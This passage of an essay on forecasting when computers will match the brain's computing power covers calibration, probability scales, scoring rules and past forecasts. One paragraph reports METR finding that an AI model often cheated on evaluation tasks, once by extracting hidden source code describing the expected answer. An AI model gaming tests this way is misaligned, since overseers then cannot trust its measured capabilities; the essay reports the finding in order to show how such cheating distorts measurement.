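Participants still gave wider ranges when they were further from the truth, and their typical error was roughly as large as the range. If a forecaster with no track record says "2030 to 2040", a reader might therefore expect the midpoint to be wrong by about ten years. This is only a rough guide, since the participants were recalling facts rather than forecasting events decades away.

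Yaniv and Foster also point out that readers can judge how informative a forecast is as soon as they read it, but must wait to learn whether it was accurate. With human-level hardware, the wait may last decades, and people may never agree on the answer. A forecaster who wants to please readers therefore has an unusually strong incentive to give too narrow a range.

The less people know, the harder it is to give an answer that is both specific enough to be useful and wide enough to be likely to be right. When they know little, no such answer exists. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, although they could make them as coarse as they liked. Being allowed to answer "don't know" let them avoid this.

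A forecaster can say "don't know" about part of a distribution. AI Impacts did so when it gave 25% to the whole period after 2040 without dividing it further.

Psychologists usually treat narrow ranges as a sign of overconfidence. In an essay, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author suggest that the ranges may instead be guesses, which people deliberately make narrow enough to be informative. If so, a person's credences could be reasonable even though the range they give isn't a 95% interval. Under either explanation, stating probabilities for fixed years is safer because the forecaster doesn't have to choose how wide a range to give.

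### Separate scales for probability and evidence

AI Impacts says "We are not confident about these estimates" of all three of its probabilities, without giving a reason. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often have to make judgements from incomplete evidence, and both fields have formal written rules for stating a probability separately from the quality of the evidence behind it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and is not a probability. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement about what it implies (low, medium or high). They consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

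US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203. It also defines seven degrees of likelihood, but with different boundaries.

| Term (ICD 203 wording in brackets where it differs) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (almost certain) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
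| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (roughly even chance) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (almost no chance) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". On both the IPCC and ICD 203 scales, AI Impacts considered it "unlikely" that human-level hardware existed in 2017 and "likely" that it would exist by 2040. But with 2025 prices and AI Impacts' 60/40 weights, the chance that the hardware has already arrived is 59%, which is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale and "likely" under ICD 203. Anyone who uses these words therefore has to say which scale they come from.

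Under the IPCC's guidance, authors use likelihood terms when their confidence is high or very high. Evidence about when human-level hardware will arrive is limited and agreement is low, so a forecast that followed this rule would report low confidence and give no likelihood. This policy is defensible for a body that reports what science has established, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide now how to spend a research budget and will act on some probability whether or not anyone states it.

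ICD 203 sets no such condition, and it tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. According to ODNI, an analyst's confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name the developments that would change it. They must also keep a confidence level and a likelihood out of the same sentence:

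> Human-level hardware will likely exist by 2040. Confidence in this judgement is low because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude.

The 2015 rule against stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence followed complaints from senior officials that combining them was confusing, the National Intelligence University (2024) reports in a paper written in 2019 and released later. The paper also found that the rule did not end the confusion. The directive never defines high, moderate or low confidence, agencies disagreed about the criteria, and analysts seem to have chosen "moderate" for most reports. The U.S. Intelligence Community approved the standards again in June 2023.

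A deeper difficulty is that the same facts affect both the probability and the confidence scales. In an example from the National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly write that the imaginary country of Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence. But writing that it will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, makes no sense because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

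Weak evidence should leave a forecaster near the probability they would have given without it. For most dramatic events that is far below 50%, so a low-confidence probability need not be close to 50%. For human-level hardware, 30% with low confidence is coherent, but a forecaster who gave 97% with low confidence would have to explain how they arrived at that number.

### Reporting resilience

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, objects to another common way of expressing doubt, making the number vaguer. Someone who thinks a famine has a 12% chance of happening may say "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely" to avoid claiming too much. Lewis argues that this discards information and still doesn't tell the reader how unsure the forecaster is. If someone later multiplies by 10% instead of 12% in a larger calculation, the result will also be a sixth too low.

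Lewis cites research in which rounding forecasters' probabilities into seven groups, the number of bands in ICD 203, made everyone's scores worse. Ordinary forecasters' scores worsened by only about 1%, and the best forecasters' scores worsened by more. The last digit of a forecast can be unreliable and still be right slightly more often than wrong.

A former intelligence analyst argues for the opposite change in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, proposing four broad bands instead of seven because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The analyst also says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official scale. That is a good argument that the scale is too cumbersome, but four bands would lose more information than seven. Stating the number is simpler than using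 either scale.

Lewis proposes keeping the precise number and stating how resilient it is. For human-level hardware, the statement might be "30%, and a month's work could move it to 15% or 50%".

The possible results have to average to the original number. Here that requires a 57% chance of ending at 15% and a 43% chance of ending at 50%. If the forecaster considers the two results equally likely, the forecast should already be their average, 32.5%.

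Forecasters should also say what could change their estimate. A month of reading might hardly change an estimate of how much computing the brain does, while a decisive experiment could change it a lot. Lewis suggests that forecasters compare themselves with a better-informed judge, such as themselves after more work, or a panel of skilled forecasters.

Probabilities in the same forecast can differ in resilience, meaning how much new information would change them. In the reconstruction, learning which set of brain estimates is right would move the chance of arrival by 2040 by 23 or 34 points, but would move the chance that the hardware had already arrived by 7 or 10 points, from 29% to 36% or 19%. Readers can't see this difference from a single disclaimer about all the estimates.

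Stating an estimate's resilience makes a forecast longer, and some readers will still take "12%" as a sign of expertise the forecaster doesn't have. Lewis accepts that the extra words are a waste when little depends on the number. But they are worth including in a published hardware forecast, because other people may use its probabilities in their own calculations.

### Separate results for separate definitions

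A range can also be wide because it combines answers to different questions. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model often cheated, on one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

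| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It could have combined the two intervals into "5 to 11,400 hours", but 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and readers would not have learned why the range was so wide. The separate results show two problems. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which more testing could fix. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from the scoring rule, so repeating the same tests would not remove it.

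METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Hardware forecasters face a similar choice when their estimate depends on numerical precision. With the narrow brain estimates, the chance that human-level hardware had arrived by the end of 2025 is 79% if it has to do 16-bit arithmetic and 12% if it has to do 32-bit arithmetic. These are two different events, and each needs its own probability. Writing "12% to 79%" would suggest great ignorance about a single event.

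Rival estimates of the brain's computing power need different treatment because they answer the same question. The forecaster should give the result under each estimate, the weight on each, and the weighted average.

### A model statement

The following statement combines AI Impacts' 60/40 weights with chip prices from the end of 2025. It gives cumulative probabilities and states confidence separately.

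This forecast was made in October 2026, using prices from the end of 2025. It gives a 59% chance that, by the end of 2025, $2.6 million could buy chips that together perform as many 16-bit operations per second as a human brain, and a 79% chance that this will have become possible by the end of 2040. The second figure includes the first, and the remaining 21% covers later dates and never. The $2.6 million is the cost of a $100-an-hour human over three years of continuous work, and it pays for the chips alone. The forecast gives 60% weight to the brain performing 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 40% weight to 10^13.5 to 10²⁵ FLOP/s (both 90% intervals). It also assumes that a dollar bought 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s in 2025 (90% interval), that this amount will grow 68-fold by the end of 2040 (90% interval 4-fold to 1,100-fold), and that memory and communication do not limit the machine. Confidence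 in the evidence is low because neuroscientists do not agree on which details of the brain matter for thinking. If the first brain range were known to be right, the two probabilities would be 79% and 99%, and if the second were, they would be 28% and 48%. The 59% and 79% already allow for this doubt, so adjusting them for it again would count it twice.

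## Checking whether the stated uncertainty was right

A forecaster who publishes 80% intervals claims that about four in five of them will contain the true value. The simplest test of calibration is to collect many of these intervals, wait for the outcomes and count how many intervals contained the true value.

This check needs a fairly large number of intervals. A calibrated forecaster who gives ten 80% intervals has only about a 3% chance that five or fewer will contain the truth, so five hits would be good evidence of overconfidence. But a forecaster whose "80%" intervals really contain the truth 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting seven or more hits out of ten. With 40 intervals, the calibrated forecaster would average 32 hits and the overconfident one 24, and mistaking one for the other is much less likely.

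The intervals should also be independent. Ten forecasts of chip prices that extrapolate the same trend tend to hit or miss together, so ten hits may be little more evidence of calibration than one.

Readers want forecasts that are calibrated and that also help them tell which events are more likely. Suppose three out of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 30% for all ten was perfectly calibrated but didn't help readers tell the events apart. One who said 90% for the three that happened and 10% for the other seven was slightly underconfident but far more useful. Scoring rules reward both qualities.

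### Scores for probabilities and intervals

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

> Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example above, the forecaster who said 30% every time averages 0.21, and the other forecaster averages 0.01.

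Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If their credence is *q* and they publish *p*, they expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone whose credence is 75% expects a score of 0.19 from publishing 75%, but 0.21 from publishing 90% to sound decisive.

The logarithmic score has the same property. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with the sign reversed here so that lower is again better. The two scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster had nearly ruled out.

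| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 4% | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| 0.4% | 0.99 | 5.52 |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The Brier score hardly distinguishes that forecast from one of 4%, but the logarithmic score does. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasts in which the tails matter, provided that nobody rounds a small probability down to zero, because a 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

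For ranges of dates, forecasters can use the interval score:

> Interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the interval missed

Here α is the probability outside the interval. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each year the event falls outside the interval adds ten points to the score. Suppose one forecaster gives 2022 to 2029, another gives 2019 to 2044, and the event happens in 2033. The narrow interval scores 7 + 10 × 4 = 47. The wide one contains the date, so it scores only its width, 25. If the event had happened in 2026, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 7 against 25. The narrow interval scores worse only if the event falls about two years or more outside it.

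The multiplier of ten gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Moving the upper end one year later adds one point for width but saves ten points if the event comes after the new end. The extra year is worth adding as long as the chance of a still later date is above 10%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance of the event falling outside it on each side, which makes it an 80% interval.

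### What a single outcome can show

AI Impacts gave a 75% chance that human-level hardware would arrive by 2040, and a rival might have given 95%. If everyone agrees in 2040 that it has arrived, the odds that the rival had the better forecast rise by a factor of only 95/75, or about 1.3. If it hasn't arrived, the odds shift in favor of AI Impacts by a factor of five (25/5). Neither outcome would show whether the events that AI Impacts calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time.

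People can't score even one forecast without an agreed test for whether the event has happened. Using the same price list in 2040, someone who thinks a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could give the AI Impacts forecast a Brier score of 0.06, while someone who thinks it does 10²³ could give it 0.56.

They can still score the parts of a forecast that don't depend on the brain. AI Impacts' range for the growth of price-performance implies an improvement of about 4-fold to 180-fold over nine years. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, price-performance rose 24-fold at 16 bits, well within that range, but only 1.6-fold at 32 bits, below the range. AI Impacts didn't specify the precision, so neither result shows whether its range was right.

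A good score on price forecasts is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict the final date. With the widest brain estimates, about 99% of the variance in the 2025 calculation comes from those estimates, so a forecaster could predict chip prices perfectly for 20 years and still be no better than anyone else at predicting when computers will match a brain.

### The 2015 forecast for communication

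People can now check one AI Impacts forecast fairly well. In May 2015, AI Impacts guessed that matching the brain's communication, 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS), would cost less than $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, though the body of the same page gives thirteen instead of fourteen. The range therefore runs from 2022 to 2028 or 2029, and AI Impacts gave no probability that the true date would fall within it.

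The benchmark's record in November 2025 was 410 trillion TEPS. NVIDIA set it with 8,192 H100 chips in a commercial data centre in Dallas, so each chip contributed about 50 billion TEPS. At $2 per chip-hour, a billion TEPS cost about four cents an hour, down from 26 cents in 2015. Matching the brain would have cost between $720 and $25,600 an hour.

Rents have risen since then. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the market expected H100 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived. But The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) puts the general rate just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. The next table adds three prices from October 2026. The transaction price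 and the advertised median come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the price at Nebius, a cloud company, comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| H100 price | Per chip-hour | Matching the brain's TEPS, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $610 to $21,700 |
| Assumed round figure | $2.00 | $720 to $25,600 |
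| Transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $985 to $35,000 |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $1,270 to $45,100 |
| Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $1,620 to $57,500 |

None of these is close to $100. Even with the lowest brain estimate, reaching $100 would require an H100 to rent for about 28 cents an hour.

The two ends of the 2015 range come from the lowest and highest brain estimates. AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, which gives about 7 years for the lowest estimate and 13 for the highest. The forecast has already failed for the lowest estimate, since the price of matching hardware should have fallen below $100 in 2022. For the highest, the price would have to fall about 350-fold by 2028. The range as a whole could still prove right if the price for the lowest estimate falls tenfold, to under $100, before 2029, but that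 looks very unlikely.

The mistake was in the growth rate. A fall from 26 cents to four cents in ten and a half years is a tenfold fall every 13 years, before adjusting for inflation. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points, but it agrees with the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts later measured for FLOP/s. At this pace, hardware that matches the lowest brain estimate would cost $100 an hour in about 2037, and hardware that matches the highest would cost that in about 2057. If we treat 2022 to 2029 as an 80% interval, arrival in 2037 would give it an interval score of 87. The range of dates does not allow for AI Impacts' own doubts about the growth rate.

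### Whether the record machine is the cheapest

All of these costs assume that the record machine's TEPS per dollar is typical, and it may not be. The same chip can have very different scores. On the June 2025 list from Graph500, which ranks computers by TEPS, a 512-server H100 cluster in the same Dallas data centre reached 127 trillion, or about 31 billion per chip. NVIDIA's own Eos cluster reached only about 12 billion per chip. NVIDIA credits the November result largely to new software that lets the chips send messages to each other directly. Better software could lower the price of TEPS again without changing the hardware.

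Much smaller machines can look cheaper still. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, includes a single server in Changsha that reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of these servers would nominally match the lowest brain estimate, and a budget of $100 an hour over three years would allow $260,000 for each. If they cost less than that, the forecast might seem to have come true.

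But the server searched a network of only about 67 million nodes and a billion links, while the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. Even at one byte per synapse, a map of the brain would need at least 180 terabytes, and this server has about three. Spreading a network over many servers requires communication between them, which is the expensive part. The record run is a much better comparison because it used 35 trillion links, though the brain still has five to nine times as many.

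AI Impacts didn't say how large the network had to be, so someone could still defend the forecast by pointing to the small server. A new version of the forecast should require a network with at least 180 trillion links. It could also name the list that will be used to resolve it. In June 2026, the November 2025 edition was still the latest on Graph500's website, so a forecast that depends on this source needs to allow for delays.

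### Early hardware dates against 2026 hardware

I. J. Good's range of 1983 to 2003 passed without a machine of human ability. Whether the hardware existed by then depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to do. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer from 2002 to 2004, sustained about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, slightly more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, which Grace converts to 3 × 10¹³. On that estimate, sufficient hardware arrived just inside Good's range, although it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the first sufficient machine came in 2008, and if it does 10¹⁸, in 2022. Good gave a number of neurons but no speed, so his own estimate doesn't determine which date is right.

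Moravec's forecast is easier to check because he gave a speed, a price and a decade. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card launched in January 2025 at $999, has a peak speed of about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits, nearly twice the speed he forecast. He was right by his own estimate of the brain's speed, but by AI Impacts' estimate the card is between 180 and 6,000 times too slow.

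Two details in the essay make this less of a success. Moravec's forecast was about general-purpose computers, which he warned may need ten or more times the resources of a specialised machine. Graphics chips are more specialised than the processors on his chart. If we discount the card's speed tenfold, it is about five times too slow, though several years of the decade remain. He also estimated that a brain's memory holds about 100 terabytes, counting one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times too little.

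Moravec offered a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. By his reckoning, the chess computer Deep Blue had one thirtieth of the brain's power when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If a computer with a thousandth of the brain's power had won, Moravec could have found an efficiency of one thousandth plausible too.

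Grace notes that by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his forecast to another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought computers were getting cheaper more slowly. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown at the time. Judged on processing speed alone, his earlier forecast was good, and the revision made it less accurate.

Kurzweil made almost the same forecast, expecting $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023. But he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and the RTX 5080 reaches only about 1/350 of that. The two men's records differ almost entirely because their brain estimates differ.

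Sandberg and Bostrom gave six dates for when a $1 million project could afford to emulate a brain, using three levels of detail and two price trends. Grace lists all six. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought GB300 chips with a combined speed of about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The last column extends the trend used earlier for AI chips, a 68-fold improvement every 15 years.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Date from supercomputer prices | Date from commodity prices | Shortfall at the end of 2025 | Date on the recent chip trend |
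|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 17-fold | 2036 |
| Detailed electrical activity | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 170,000-fold | 2068 |
| Chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 170-million-fold | 2093 |

The 2019 date was wrong. The shortfall is larger for complete machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the price of a "rack" of B300 chips outside China at about $600,000. If this means a server with eight chips, as the price suggests, $1 million falls short by a factor of about 30.

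The other two dates from supercomputer prices now look hopeless. To meet the 2033 date, price-performance would have to grow fivefold every year. The fastest computer listed in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) is China's LineShine, which sustains 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits. That is thousands of times too slow for the second level of detail. LineShine was still the fastest in November, according to TOP500 (2026). All three dates come from the same failed price forecast, applied to three levels of detail.

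The dates based on commodity prices can't be confirmed or ruled out yet, but they look reasonable so far. Which row matters again depends on how much computing power it takes to match the brain. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a $1 million project could afford it before 2017. In that case, all six dates are far too late as forecasts of human-level hardware, though they may be good forecasts of emulation.

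### The record of other long-range forecasts

Reviews of past technology forecasts suggest that computing is easier to forecast than most subjects. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel review the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. Albright links this higher rate to the steady trends behind those fields. If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident overall but about right on computers and communication.

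Even in computing, a list of predictions can do much worse than this. In 2020, volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong judged 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made for 2019. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true and two thirds false or weakly false. Many of these predictions were about how people would use computers, which depends on much more than price.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared several hundred forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it, so forecasters' reputation for optimism is not enough reason to add a few years to a hardware forecast.

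Hardly any of these forecasts came with probabilities, so reviewers can count how many came true but can't say much about calibration. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) had the same problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy of forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more. He found it difficult to learn much from them because many forecasts were too vague to judge and few included the forecaster's level of confidence.

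The best evidence on overconfidence comes from forecasts of cost. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts calculated from past trends, and checked both against costs in 2019. The calculated 90% ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Six is a small sample, and policies favouring clean energy affected several of the technologies at once.

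Calculated ranges can also be too narrow. Actual squared errors were about twice what Farmer and Lafond's simpler formula predicted. If errors follow a bell curve, the formula's "90%" intervals would contain the true cost about 75% of the time.

### Publishing a forecast that others can score

A forecaster can make scoring possible by publishing several smaller forecasts beside the main one, each with a date and a named source. Prices are the obvious choice. S&P Global Energy has begun to publish daily American rental prices for four Nvidia chips, including the H100. A forecast based on them might read:

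> On the last business day of 2030, the lowest on-demand price that S&P Global Energy publishes for any chip, divided by the chip's peak 16-bit speed, will be between $0.33 and $3.93 an hour per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (80% interval, median $1.15). If S&P stops publishing, the forecast uses the median advertised price of at least 30 companies.

These numbers start from the median advertised price in October 2026, $3.53, for an H100, which does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They come from applying Farmer and Lafond's method over four years and adding the price forecast's allowance for shortages. The interval is 1.07 orders of magnitude wide, so it scores 1.07 if it contains the price. If the price were $5, it would score 2.1. Scoring in orders of magnitude makes sense here because an error from $1 to $2 is as serious as one from $2 to $4.

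Assumptions about the brain need their own small forecasts. A forecaster could state the chance that a simulated fly will pass a list of behavioural tests by 2035, and give that chance separately under each model of the brain. The result would provide a score for the forecaster and change the weights on the models.

Forecasters also have to keep old versions of their forecasts. If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance for 300 days, raised it to 90% for the last 65, and then saw the event happen, the final version alone would have a Brier score of 0.01. The average score over all 365 days would be 0.40, which more fairly reflects the forecasts readers had during that time.

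Forecasters should explain each revision, separating new evidence from corrected mistakes and changed definitions. They should also compare probabilities for the same year. Recalculating the 2017 AI Impacts forecast with 2025 prices raised the chance of human-level hardware by 2040 only from 75% to 79%. The recalculation also gives a 59% chance that such hardware has already arrived, but this doesn't replace the 30% that AI Impacts gave in 2017, because the 59% covers eight more years.

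Readers can learn something from revisions even when nobody can tell whether the event has happened. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show how much a sensible forecaster's probability should move on average:

> Expected sum of squared changes = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − expected value of *p*(1 − *p*) at the end

Here *p*₀ is the starting probability and *p* the latest one. For a forecast that starts at 75%, the expected total of the squared changes is at most 0.19. A forecaster who moves between 75% and 45% six times has a total of 0.54 and is probably overreacting to news. One forecaster can exceed the limit by chance, so the test works better on a collection of forecasts.

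### When the event may have passed

Human-level hardware could have arrived without anyone noticing, so a forecaster who reaches 2027 without seeing it would be wrong to move probability from earlier years to later ones, as they would for a visible event. A year in which no one notices its arrival provides no evidence about the price of computing or the computing power of the brain.

The absence of human-level AI is weak evidence that the hardware has not arrived. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 59% chance that the hardware has arrived, and that human-level AI would already exist with a probability of 20% if it had and 2% if it hadn't. Seeing no such AI lowers the 59% to 54%. Someone who thought hardware was nearly all that mattered would use a figure far above 20% and lower the 59% much further.

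A public log of dates would let people score forecasts later. The forecaster records when $100 an hour first bought 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, along with the numerical precision and kind of machine. If neuroscientists agreed in 2045 that a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, anyone could look up when $100 an hour first bought that much, which was about 2025 for 16-bit chips at peak speed. AI Impacts gave a 45% chance to the period from 2018 to 2040, so its forecast would get a logarithmic score of 0.80, where lower is better. A forecast that gave each of the three periods an equal chance would get 1.10.

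## Presenting the forecast to policymakers

Most policymakers will learn about a forecast of human-level hardware from someone else's summary. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, point out that senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from their staff. A summary can leave out something essential, and an official who reads only the summary has no way to notice.

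### How a distribution becomes one date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute first asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

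These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. To get overall probabilities, a reader has to multiply the probabilities given for these dates by 80%.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Someone who takes 2050 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not overstates the chance by ten percentage points. On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. (The products are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

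The institute's own article includes the condition in the text but leaves it out of the heading above, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Anyone who quotes the heading reports the wrong probability.

A briefing can easily omit the definition of AGI. The institute counts a system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An official who hears "AGI by 2050" may imagine a much weaker system, which could arrive years sooner.

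A year in a title can also mislead readers, who can easily mistake it for a median forecast. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. *AGI Forecasting*, from the small JLW Newsletter, treats 2027 as a median forecast and says it "slipped" by three years, to 2030. But a scenario follows one possible course of events, and its authors can expect a later date, as Lifland did. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates in both directions, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026).

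Comparisons between forecasters lose even more information. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that scores a well-known essay of the same name, lists seven forecasts in a column headed "AGI timeline". One is Elon Musk's "by end of 2026", which has no probability, and another is a 28% chance by 2030. A third attributes "50% by 2040" to the survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, whose headline dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The post warns that definitions vary but concludes that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The only 2033 in the table comes from Metaculus, so part of that fall may reflect different people answering different questions.

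When a forecast date depends on a condition, forecasters can state the probability of that condition beside the date. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 39% chance that the United States would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026, then gave one date for the end of hostilities if that happened and another if it didn't. Sentinel also gave a median of 2039 for artificial superintelligence, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. That forecast names its conditions, but a reader who doesn't know how likely a slowdown is can't turn 2039 into an overall probability.

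In a brief, it is better still to do the multiplication for the reader:

> The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance that most of the experts will agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 20% chance that they will not agree before 2100.

There is little reason to choose a bare date for its persuasive effect. Some communicators may prefer dates because an early study of climate messages suggested that telling people when something will happen sounds more certain than telling them whether it will. FORRT's *When, not if*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later studies that found no difference.

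### How readers fill in a range

A range gives two dates, and readers have to imagine the probabilities between them. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015, *At Home on the Range?*) found that people differ substantially in the distribution they imagine. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* suggests that people shown temperature forecast charts picture something close to a bell curve. The type of chart also seems to change how much probability they place outside the range.

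Readers who see only the 80% interval from the 2017 hardware forecast could underestimate the chance of arrival by 2040. In the reconstruction of that forecast, the interval runs from 2006 to 2078. A reader who assumes a bell curve over those years would put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 47%, and one who spreads the 80% evenly would put it at 48%. The chance in the reconstruction is 72%, because most of the probability lies in the early part of the range.

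A higher coverage level can make the problem worse. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, readers who saw intervals with very high coverage more often pictured a flat or overly spread-out distribution than readers who saw moderate coverage, such as 75%. Highly numerate readers made more accurate estimates overall but were also more prone to picture a flat distribution.

*Seeing What You Want to See* reports two further studies by Dieckmann's group, in which people's motivations and worldviews also affected the distribution they saw behind an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy and intelligence did not explain the effect, but it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A minister who would rather not spend money and a campaigner can both accurately quote a range of 2006 to 2078, but the minister can use it to plan for the 2070s and the campaigner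 can use it to say that the hardware may have existed for years.

Forecasters can make it harder to single out an unlikely date by adding the median and the range that contains the middle half of the probability. For the 2017 reconstruction, the median is 2026 and the middle half runs from 2016 to 2043. A minister can still prefer 2078, but anyone who reads the brief can see that 2078 is far from the most likely part of the range.

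### Officials and the width of an interval

Vivalt and Coville tested whether people who work on policy pay enough attention to an interval's width. They surveyed 400 people with ties to the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were split almost evenly between researchers and practitioners, such as aid agency staff.

Each respondent first gave a probability distribution for the effect of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies and gave a new distribution. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one of the results was better or worse than the respondent had expected, and whether the intervals around the results were narrow, wide or missing.

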